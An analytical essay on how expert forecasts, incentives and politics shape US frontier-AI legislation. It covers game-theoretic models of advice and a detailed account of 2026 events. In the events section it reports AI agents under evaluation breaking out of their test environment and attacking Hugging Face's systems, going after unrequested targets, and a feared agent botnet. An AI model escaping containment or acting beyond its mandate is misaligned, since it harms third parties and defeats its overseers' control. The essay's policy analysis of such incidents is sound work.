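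In the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, the economists gave all six policies a higher chance of adoption by the end of 2026 than the superforecasters did. If none passes, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.4 to 1, assuming the six outcomes are independent. It would take many more such questions, including some about bills that pass, to know whether superforecasters understand Congress better than economists do.

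### AI systems as forecasters

The most successful new generalists are AI systems. Developers connect language models to news searches and other data, run them several times on a question and combine the answers. Metaculus tests such bots against ten of its Pro forecasters, whom it picks for their records. It scores the two teams on

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the ten best bots averaged about −20, which means that the Pros typically gave the true outcome a probability 22% higher, say 61% instead of 50%. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last gap is far too small to separate from luck. In the spring season, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, according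 to *FutureEval Spring Results*, so anything from a modest lead for the Pros to a small one for the bots was plausible. Pros still took the top four places in the summer's individual rankings.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about four months.

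The comparison with superforecasters is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the Institute adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty. The objection is sound, though the company has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions are about subjects such as weather and share prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgement.

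In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. AI has reached parity but has not yet won, so none of these forecasts has been proven wrong, though the superforecasters look closest so far. Some of them predicted an early date because they thought the test was too easy for AI.

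Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 human and AI entrants on the leaderboard clearly beat that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Copying the market price would have done as well as the superforecasters' median on those questions.

The most useful questions for policy are conditional, and AI systems haven't yet been shown to answer these well. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists who spoke to the blog's author thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The systems also underestimate AI progress, as people do. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't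 fix this, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

Price may matter more to a legislator's staff than a small gain in accuracy. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Staff could use such an AI system to get a new estimate every morning of whether the testing bill will reach a vote by June. They would have much less reason to trust the same system's estimate of how much passing the bill would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

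## How technical, commercial and political experts come to work at cross-purposes

Advisers who forecast well can still mislead a senator, because what they tell her also depends on what they want and what they expect others to do. The handover errors described earlier can happen even among people with the same aim. When aims or expectations differ, each person can respond sensibly to the others and the result, whether a law or no law, can still be one that few of them wanted.

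### Asking only for what seems feasible

A researcher might think that AI could kill everyone and that companies should stop building more capable systems, but ask only for annual safety reports because he expects Congress to refuse a halt. A senator who hears this request might assume that anyone who feared extinction would ask for more, and conclude that the danger is mild. She would then be less willing to support a strong law, making the refusal he expected more likely.

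Suppose she starts with a 30% chance that the danger is severe. She assumes that experts know the answer and ask for what they want, which is a strong law if the danger is severe and a modest one if it isn't. A modest request then takes her to 0%. If she knew that half of the worried experts soften their requests, it would take her only to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 18%.

If she knew that all of them do, she would learn nothing from the request and would stay at 30%. So softening misleads her most when she doesn't know about it.

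In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe, who want to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence, accuse many in the AI safety community of privately thinking that progress should already have stopped while more loudly praising "responsible scaling policies". Under these policies, companies promise more safeguards as their models improve. Leahy and Gabe argue that this praise makes it harder for anyone else to ask for a halt, because listeners mistake the milder position for the experts' consensus. They say people have told them many times that theirs is a minority view.

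Leahy and Gabe call it lying when people who believe AI progress should stop ask policymakers only for milder measures. One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. A follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, complains about readers who said that lies of omission are not lies. A senator who hears only the mild request ends up with the same wrong belief whether or not the omission is called a lie. Another reader raised a stronger objection by asking whether most of the people accused really believe that progress should stop. If they don't, their mild requests reflect their views. Leahy and Gabe's evidence is mostly private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

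Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that he advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill, to be much more explicit about extinction and to include tougher rules. He summarizes the bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, though it also required them to be able to shut a model down. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived.

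Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He points to Senator Ted Cruz's claim that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance's claim that it would protect the existing technology giants. Soares thinks these remarks show that politicians saw a dispute about an ordinary young industry. But neither man had a vote in California, and both could have said the same about a blunter bill. California has since enacted the milder disclosure rule mentioned earlier, which fits the drafter's reading a little better. Soares accepts that the episode does not favor either view.

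Soares has some newer evidence that experts underestimate their listeners. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests would go no further than saying that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also sought endorsements for a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly. But praising a book takes less commitment than voting for a bill, and most elected officials declined to comment.

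There is a good case for moderation too. Buck Shlegeris, who works on cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt, argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that advisers who make modest requests stay well informed. He spends his time trying to persuade company staff who know the subject and notice weak arguments, and because he asks for specific things, he can see whether staff do them. Campaigners for radical change mostly address people who can't correct the campaigners' mistakes. Shlegeris adds that this advantage doesn't make the moderates' strategy right, and that working inside a company carries substantial risks.

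Yudkowsky objected that people who try to sound moderate end up with moderate beliefs, such as a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Another reader answered that moderate strategies are different from moderate beliefs. That matters here because the senator can be misled only about beliefs. With the invented numbers used earlier, the modest version of the testing bill was worth more than the strong one under present conditions, so an adviser who fears the worst could still sensibly ask for the modest version.

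Speaking mildly now to win a stronger law later is harder to defend. David Manheim argues in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (2026) that almost nobody can predict such indirect effects. (The Overton window is the range of views that people treat as respectable.) Effective altruists spent years using cautious language about AI risk, he says, and then a sudden advance in the technology interested the public almost overnight. By then the movement's public position was vaguer than its private one. Exaggerating to shift the window can also fail. Activists chose the slogan "Defund the Police" in 2020 partly to make smaller reforms look moderate, and Republicans used it against Democrats who had never supported it. Manheim concedes that legislative negotiations may be different, since the professionals involved get quick feedback.

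The mechanism stops when the adviser states separately how great he thinks the danger is, what law he would ideally want, and what he is asking for. He could tell the senator that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, would prefer a halt, and is asking for a testing law because this Congress might pass one. He may lose some access by saying so. A senator can protect herself by asking every adviser what they would want if any bill could pass.

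### Different pictures of the problem

Two advisers can misunderstand each other even when they speak frankly and request the same law. In September 2023, during the Effective Altruism Forum's debate week on pausing AI, Will Aldred described a gap between policy staff and technical researchers. The policy staff he had talked to thought the main task was making every developer pay the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and effort it takes to make a system safe. Many technical researchers, and policy researchers at organisations close to them, doubted that any feasible amount would be enough, so they wanted governments to slow or stop development while researchers looked for a solution.

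Suppose a policy adviser and a researcher both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if developers do nothing extra. The adviser thinks three months of safety work before each release would cut it to 1%, while the researcher thinks it would cut it only to 9%. Both support a testing bill, but the adviser sees it as most of the solution, with enforcement as the remaining problem, and the researcher sees it as a small first step. They may not notice that they disagree until a developer does the work, passes every test and asks to release its system.

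The gap also affects how they would write the bill. If developers can afford to make their systems safe, it may be enough for the law to require checks that they have done the safety work. If they can't, officials need the power to stop a release, which the Senate's version does not give them. The researcher might still value that version, because bad test results could persuade Congress that the problem is hard.

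Aldred based his observation on only about five people in or near government, and called it an oversimplification. An earlier forum discussion, based on a small sample of unpublished strategy documents, reported much the same gap. It suggested that the gap persists partly because researchers who privately doubt their methods rarely publish those doubts. A policy adviser who reads only the published work will think the technical problem is closer to being solved than the researchers do.

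People who disagree about how hard alignment is (making AI systems pursue the aims we want) can cancel each other out when they campaign in public. Herd, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, reasons that those who think it is very hard will demand a shutdown, while those who think it is easier will call for more safety research. One reply was that the difficulty alone doesn't settle the policy. Someone can think the danger is high and still expect government involvement to make it worse, or think the danger is moderate and want governments to end the race between developers.

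Experts with different views of AI can also come to identify with rival groups, and those who then change their position may lose friends. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) discusses the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but people who work on AI policy strongly criticized it. The dispute revealed a growing conflict between people concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those concerned about more powerful future systems.

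The senator could expose the misunderstanding by asking each adviser how far the risk would fall if developers spent twice as much on safety, or ten times as much. The policy adviser and the researcher above would give very different answers, which would show her that their support for the same bill rests on different beliefs. It also helps if some people do both technical and policy work. Aldred thought it a hopeful sign that one technical researcher had recently started drafting bills.

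### Advice from people with a stake in the answer

Developers know most about their own systems, but they also want to sell them. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a listener can learn from an adviser with different aims, when the adviser faces no penalty for what he says and the listener can't check it.

To apply their standard example, suppose the danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The senator wants the law to be exactly as strict as the danger requires. A critic of the industry knows the true number but always wants the law to be 10 points stricter. If the senator believed the critic's exact figures, the critic would report 60 when the truth was 50. She would learn to subtract 10, so the critic would report 70, and exact figures would no longer be informative.

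The critic can still tell the senator honestly whether the danger is above or below 30. If the critic says "below", the senator's best choice is 15, the middle of that range. If the critic says "above", it is 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the critic wants a law of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When the danger is 20, the critic wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the critic has no reason to lie. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a developer that always wants the law to be 10 points laxer.

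| Adviser | What the senator can believe | Strictness she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | "Below 30" or "above 30" | 15 or 65 |
| Developer | "Below 70" or "above 70" | 35 or 85 |

A developer's warning is more informative than its reassurance, because "above 70" leaves a range of 30 points, while "below 70" leaves a range of 70. The reverse is true for critics, so the senator should pay particular attention when one says a danger is small.

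The number of different messages she can believe depends on how far apart their aims are. If the gap is b on a scale from 0 to 1, she can believe at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1.

A gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more only one is possible, so the adviser says the same thing whatever the truth is.

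Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 may be an example of coarse advice. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post recounts that Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could describe anything from a financial crash to extinction. An executive who wanted some regulation, but less than a frightened Senate might impose, would have reason to be that vague, but so would a witness who wasn't sure.

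Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the senator being unable to check. Suppose instead that developers can publish their test results but can't fake them, and everyone knows they have results. Developers with the best results will publish. The senator will then think worse of the rest, so the best of those will publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each described this process in 1981. It fails if a silent developer might have run no tests, which is an argument for making tests compulsory.

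Hearing a second adviser can also help, depending on which way that adviser leans. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. If both experts want to push her in the same direction, she never does better by hearing both than by hearing only the more useful one. Hearing both always helps when they want to push her in opposite directions, and with a chance for rebuttal she may learn the whole truth. A senator who has heard one developer argue for lax rules should therefore invite a critic before inviting a second developer.

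However, critics of AI companies are not fully informed, because they usually can't see a company's models or internal tests. This means they can't contradict a false claim about them. Two developers might also know different things, which would make the second worth hearing after all. Giving independent testers access to the models would make a real hearing more like the one Krishna and Morgan describe.

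In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole give a different reason for hearing opposed advisers: people need an incentive to look for evidence. Suppose the senator hires one neutral investigator and can reward him only if his findings change her position. If he finds a strong argument for the testing bill, she changes her mind and he gets the reward. If he keeps looking and finds an equally strong argument against it, the two cancel out and he gets nothing, so he has a reason to stop early. Two advocates, each rewarded if their side wins, will both keep looking. They will also hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the arrangement works only if the opponent can find it.

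Political experts have interests too. A legislative aide who dislikes a strong bill can say that it will never pass, and nobody can prove him wrong if his forecast stops anyone from introducing it. A researcher who softens her request because of this forecast has followed biased advice without realising it. She could also ask an aide who favours the bill about its chances, and compare the two answers.

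### Waiting for others

The two developers who would each test if the other did are in what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases at once** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will test, A does best by testing, because 4 is more than 3. If A is sure that B will release, A does best by releasing, because 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both developers prefer the one in which they test. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is better for A when

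4p > 3p + 2 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A developer can thus want testing, think its rival probably wants it too, and still release.

Coordinating on testing gets harder with more developers. Suppose there are six, testing is worthwhile only if all of them do it, and each is independently 90% likely to test. The chance that the other five all test is 0.9^5, or 59%, which is below the two-thirds threshold. All six may then release without testing, even though each had good reason to trust any one of the others.

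A prisoner's dilemma can look the same to an outside observer. The game becomes one if a developer that releases while its rival tests gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it captures the whole market.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases at once** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by releasing whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by testing. B has the same incentive, so both release and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both tested. Assurance that B will test is not enough, because A would still release even if it were certain of that.

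A penalty of 1.5 for releasing instead of testing would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which A tests if it is more than 50% sure that B will. With a penalty above 2, A tests whatever it expects B to do. The Senate bill's daily fine could have either effect, or neither, depending on how much a developer gains by releasing first. Developers who face this choice repeatedly might also both test without a law, if each can quickly see that the other has cheated and respond in the next round.

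The senator can't find out which game the developers are in by asking them whether they would test if their rivals did. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains when the other tests, so each would say yes to encourage it. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can be weak even in some assurance games. In the first table, a developer that plans to release gets 3 if its rival tests and only 2 if it doesn't, so it also has a reason to promise to test. Promises to test therefore need to be backed by inspections or by consequences for breaking them.

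People sometimes coordinate without a law. *Coordination by common knowledge*, citing research by De Freitas and colleagues on common knowledge and cooperation, suggests that it can be enough for everyone to know about a danger and to know that the others know. This could solve an assurance game if people believe one another, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where both developers may fully understand the danger and release their systems anyway.

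Experts and politicians can also stay silent because each is waiting for others to speak first. Soares says that some members of Congress praised his book privately but that none would endorse it in public. If they fear only being first, they could publish a joint statement. Leahy and Gabe similarly propose that funders, researchers and company leaders all speak up if they believe progress should stop. But a joint statement would not help members who would lose votes by speaking even if everyone else did.

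### Ordinary politics and technical advice

These remedies assume that better information about AI would affect policy, but Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that it often won't. Once voters care about an AI issue, he expects economic worries, cultural grievances and party coalitions to shape policy more than its merits do. People who fear that AI will take their jobs, for example, will blame it for unemployment from any cause. Politicians will take up AI when it helps them make a point they already wanted to make. In his view, Bernie Sanders supports a pause because it fits his case against large corporations, and Josh Hawley criticises AI companies because he already opposed big technology firms.

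Such coalitions are better at blocking laws than at writing them. Leicht's example is the defeat of proposals for a moratorium on AI regulation. The opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and they agree little on what to do instead.

In another essay, Leicht uses the same reasoning to explain the influence of the "tech right", the technology figures close to the Trump administration. They offer expertise, money and business contacts but few votes, so they do best on issues that most voters ignore. He thinks one reason they attack AI safety advocates more than they attack people worried about jobs is that no Republican senator belongs to the safety movement, so the attacks offend nobody in the coalition. Technical advisers who take those attacks as objections to their evidence may waste a lot of time answering them.

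Leicht is also sceptical of bills like Hawley and Blumenthal's, because proposing a bill that will probably fail lets a senator look concerned without giving up much. The same senator might behave differently if he had to govern. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bill may be cheap talk. But Leicht offers examples, not measurements, and his theory can explain almost any position after the fact. It would be more convincing if support for AI laws rose and fell with prices and unemployment during periods when AI changed little.

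If Leicht is right, technical advisers should do most of their work before an issue becomes prominent, preparing policies that politicians will find useful once the public pays attention. On jobs, for example, he would explain to populists that a higher corporate income tax is as popular as a tax on AI usage and does less damage. He would keep laws that need precise wording, including rules for frontier AI, out of the public eye for as long as possible so that industry and its critics can compromise. He warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, their opponents will have to stir up the public, and the resulting rules will probably be worse for everyone.

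This advice conflicts with Leahy and Gabe's only when an adviser has to choose between a quiet compromise and a public campaign. Otherwise, he can tell a senator frankly, in private, that he fears human extinction and still help her write a dull clause about testing standards.

That choice depends partly on how much good a compromise would do. Suppose a public campaign has a 20% chance of producing a strong law worth 10 and otherwise produces a clumsy one worth −1. Its expected value is

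0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2.

A policy adviser who thinks modest testing would remove most of the danger might value a quiet compromise at 3, and would avoid the campaign. A researcher who thinks such testing would remove very little of the danger might value the same compromise at 0.5, and would campaign. Leicht accepts that people who think the odds of disaster are unbearably high will take this kind of gamble. The adviser should check whether they disagree about politics, or only about how much testing would help, before treating the researcher as politically naive.

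Leicht's plan delays the public's say on a technology that affects everyone. He admits that this troubles him, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution before voters judge it. This argument is weaker if companies help write the compromise and the public learns of it only afterwards. Publishing the text and the advisers' names would let voters judge the compromise, but it would also make the issue harder to keep quiet.

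## The 2026 appeals to slow AI development and the response in Washington

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. Within days, the President and the Speaker of the House replied that no new law should require it to. Six companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but by early December Congress still had not agreed on a plan for a frontier AI law. Most of the people involved stated their views within a few days of one another, which makes their disagreements easier to see.

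### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

During an evaluation in July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic has reported a similar scare, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Some later coverage misreported the OpenAI incident in ways that gave readers less reason to be alarmed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* calls the attack an experiment, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls it a joint project of OpenAI and Hugging Face, although Hugging Face was the victim.

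On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relayed a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. They could move quickly because Thune and Klobuchar had got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

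Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. His phrase "pacing the frontier" is also the title of a letter by AI company employees, and he linked to the letter's website. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

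Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, none of which would halt training:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
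- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's, because both of Amodei's reasons concern what happens inside a company before release. Withholding a product would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they were still under evaluation.

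### The week of 14 September

Congress returned from its recess on Monday 14 September, and the House had four legislative days left before members left to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had already said on CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race to China. That Monday, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies and called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On Tuesday, Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that the companies could regulate themselves, and that "if they want to slow it down, they should".

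Those who wanted Congress to act asked for very different things. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, which needs no legislation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action in line with leading AI figures' statements about slowing down. Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill.

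The Senate negotiators had not published the text of their bill. Thune, the Republican majority leader, questioned whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy John Barrasso did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the relevant committee, was not part of the talks and wanted independent testing. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Altman and Amodei had agreed on Saturday that the industry should slow down, but by Monday their companies disagreed over the most advanced negotiation in the Senate.

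### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists signatories from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, but AP names Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

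The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It leaves the companies to develop common standards and names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

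The external auditor resembles Amodei's first step, though a visiting auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company. Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so an executive who had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier could sign the accord and carry out every part of it without slowing down.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the new group, which will consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies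 to account, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The accord got its first reported deadlines on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to know whether the controls work.

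Even if the companies meet every date, it will be hard to tell what the accord contributed. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators 17 days before signing it, and OpenAI had matched that promise. The accord's effect would be easier to see at a company that had no plans for outside scrutiny before September. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by November, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

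### The elections and the bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

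This is not clearly a mandate for AI safety laws, since voters in another survey named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues, according to News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*. Opposition to a data centre is also weak evidence of someone's views on testing frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) connects the opposition to a wider belief that AI does more harm than good, but earlier CBS polling traced it to worries about the environment and local resources. An AP poll from September, which bears more directly on the appeals to slow down, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

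| Bill | Main provision | Position after the elections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, outside audits and emergency orders | 11 co-sponsors; under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Sponsor planned to push it in the new Congress |
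| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Federal permitting, and protection from data centres' energy costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it |

According to Crowell & Moring's account of 18 November, only the last of these had reached a Senate vote, and it concerns permits and electricity bills. AP's survey of the field on 4 December mentions no vote on any safety bill.

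In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development generally. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier development. The people asking for a slowdown therefore disagreed with one another about as sharply as some of them disagreed with Johnson.

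### Where the judgements differed

Amodei and Johnson were partly answering different questions about the danger. Johnson dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity, while Amodei's forecast for the next year concerned a botnet and its economic damage. Someone could easily reject the first idea and accept the second. This is one of the few disagreements that events could partly settle soon, because Amodei's window for the botnet runs from about March to September 2027. If no botnet does such damage by then, that would not show he was wrong, since he said only that one could be capable of it, but it should lower confidence in the forecast.

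His interests make the warning harder to judge. As the previous section explained, a senator can usually learn more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance. That reasoning assumes developers want lax rules, but the leading companies might gain from an agreement that stops rivals catching up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. On the other hand, Anthropic accepted evaluators before any other company had to, and Musk agreed with the warning although his company was behind the leaders. He did not expect research to slow, however.

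On China, Johnson argued against a moratorium, but Amodei had not asked for one. They actually disagree about whether America could slow down at all without losing its lead. Amodei thinks it could if it restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stopped rivals from copying its models. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's government-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. That reaction makes his third step look difficult, though Washington and Beijing took steps in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

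Johnson's suggestion that companies should slow down if they want to makes sense for one company acting alone, but that company may lose customers to the others, as in the assurance game described earlier. Amodei's second step was meant to solve this problem, and he said that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging without government support. He was probably thinking of competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. If so, Johnson was inviting the companies to do something that they could not do together without legal risk. A law that only permitted such agreements would be compatible with Johnson's remarks because it would force nobody to slow down, but it would also give large companies the kind of protection that worries Ferguson.

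The dispute over state laws is less about danger. The original FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, says that companies cannot survive under 50 different sets of rules. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies replies that Republican states have led the way in holding technology companies to account while Congress did little. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change. A change that wins over Democrats and safety groups could therefore lose the Republican votes needed to pass the bill over a veto.

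The parties also had different expectations about what could pass. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and seemed ready to wait until then, WYSO reported. They were right about the election, but Trump has promised to use his veto to force them to compromise. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the veto threat, predicting that it will stop heavy regulation and leave room for narrow laws. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants mandatory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. Neither Cato nor Purser gave a probability or a date.

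### Waiting, different aims or a smaller danger

One explanation for the outcome is that each side was waiting for the other. If so, a public first move should have led to others, and to some extent it did. Altman matched the promise on evaluators within hours, and the accord, with its external auditors, followed within three weeks. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to then turn some of them into law. The accord allows for this.

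This explanation works less well for the pace of development, because the heads of the main companies had said they wanted to slow down and the government no longer had to wait for them. Trump still refused, and Democrats waited for an election.

The second explanation, that the sides wanted different things, fits Congress best. Sanders wanted a ban, Cantwell wanted independent tests and Republican leaders wanted the industry closely involved. Agreeing on the size of the danger would not necessarily have changed any of their positions. Some objections from outside Congress also reflect different aims. The Cato Institute accepts that a broad power to shut models down might be an efficient way to stop an incident, but it fears that a president would use it against companies he dislikes, so it wants clear thresholds and review by a judge. Different aims explain why no single bill gathered enough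 support, but not why Trump and Johnson resisted any new law.

The third explanation is that officials thought the danger was smaller. Trump spoke of a hoax and Johnson of exaggeration, which supports this. Republican senators also did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, as they probably would have if they expected a catastrophe. But in June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for checking frontier models before release, and the government had suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that officials saw some danger in AI. They probably took cyberattacks seriously and discounted the more extreme scenarios.

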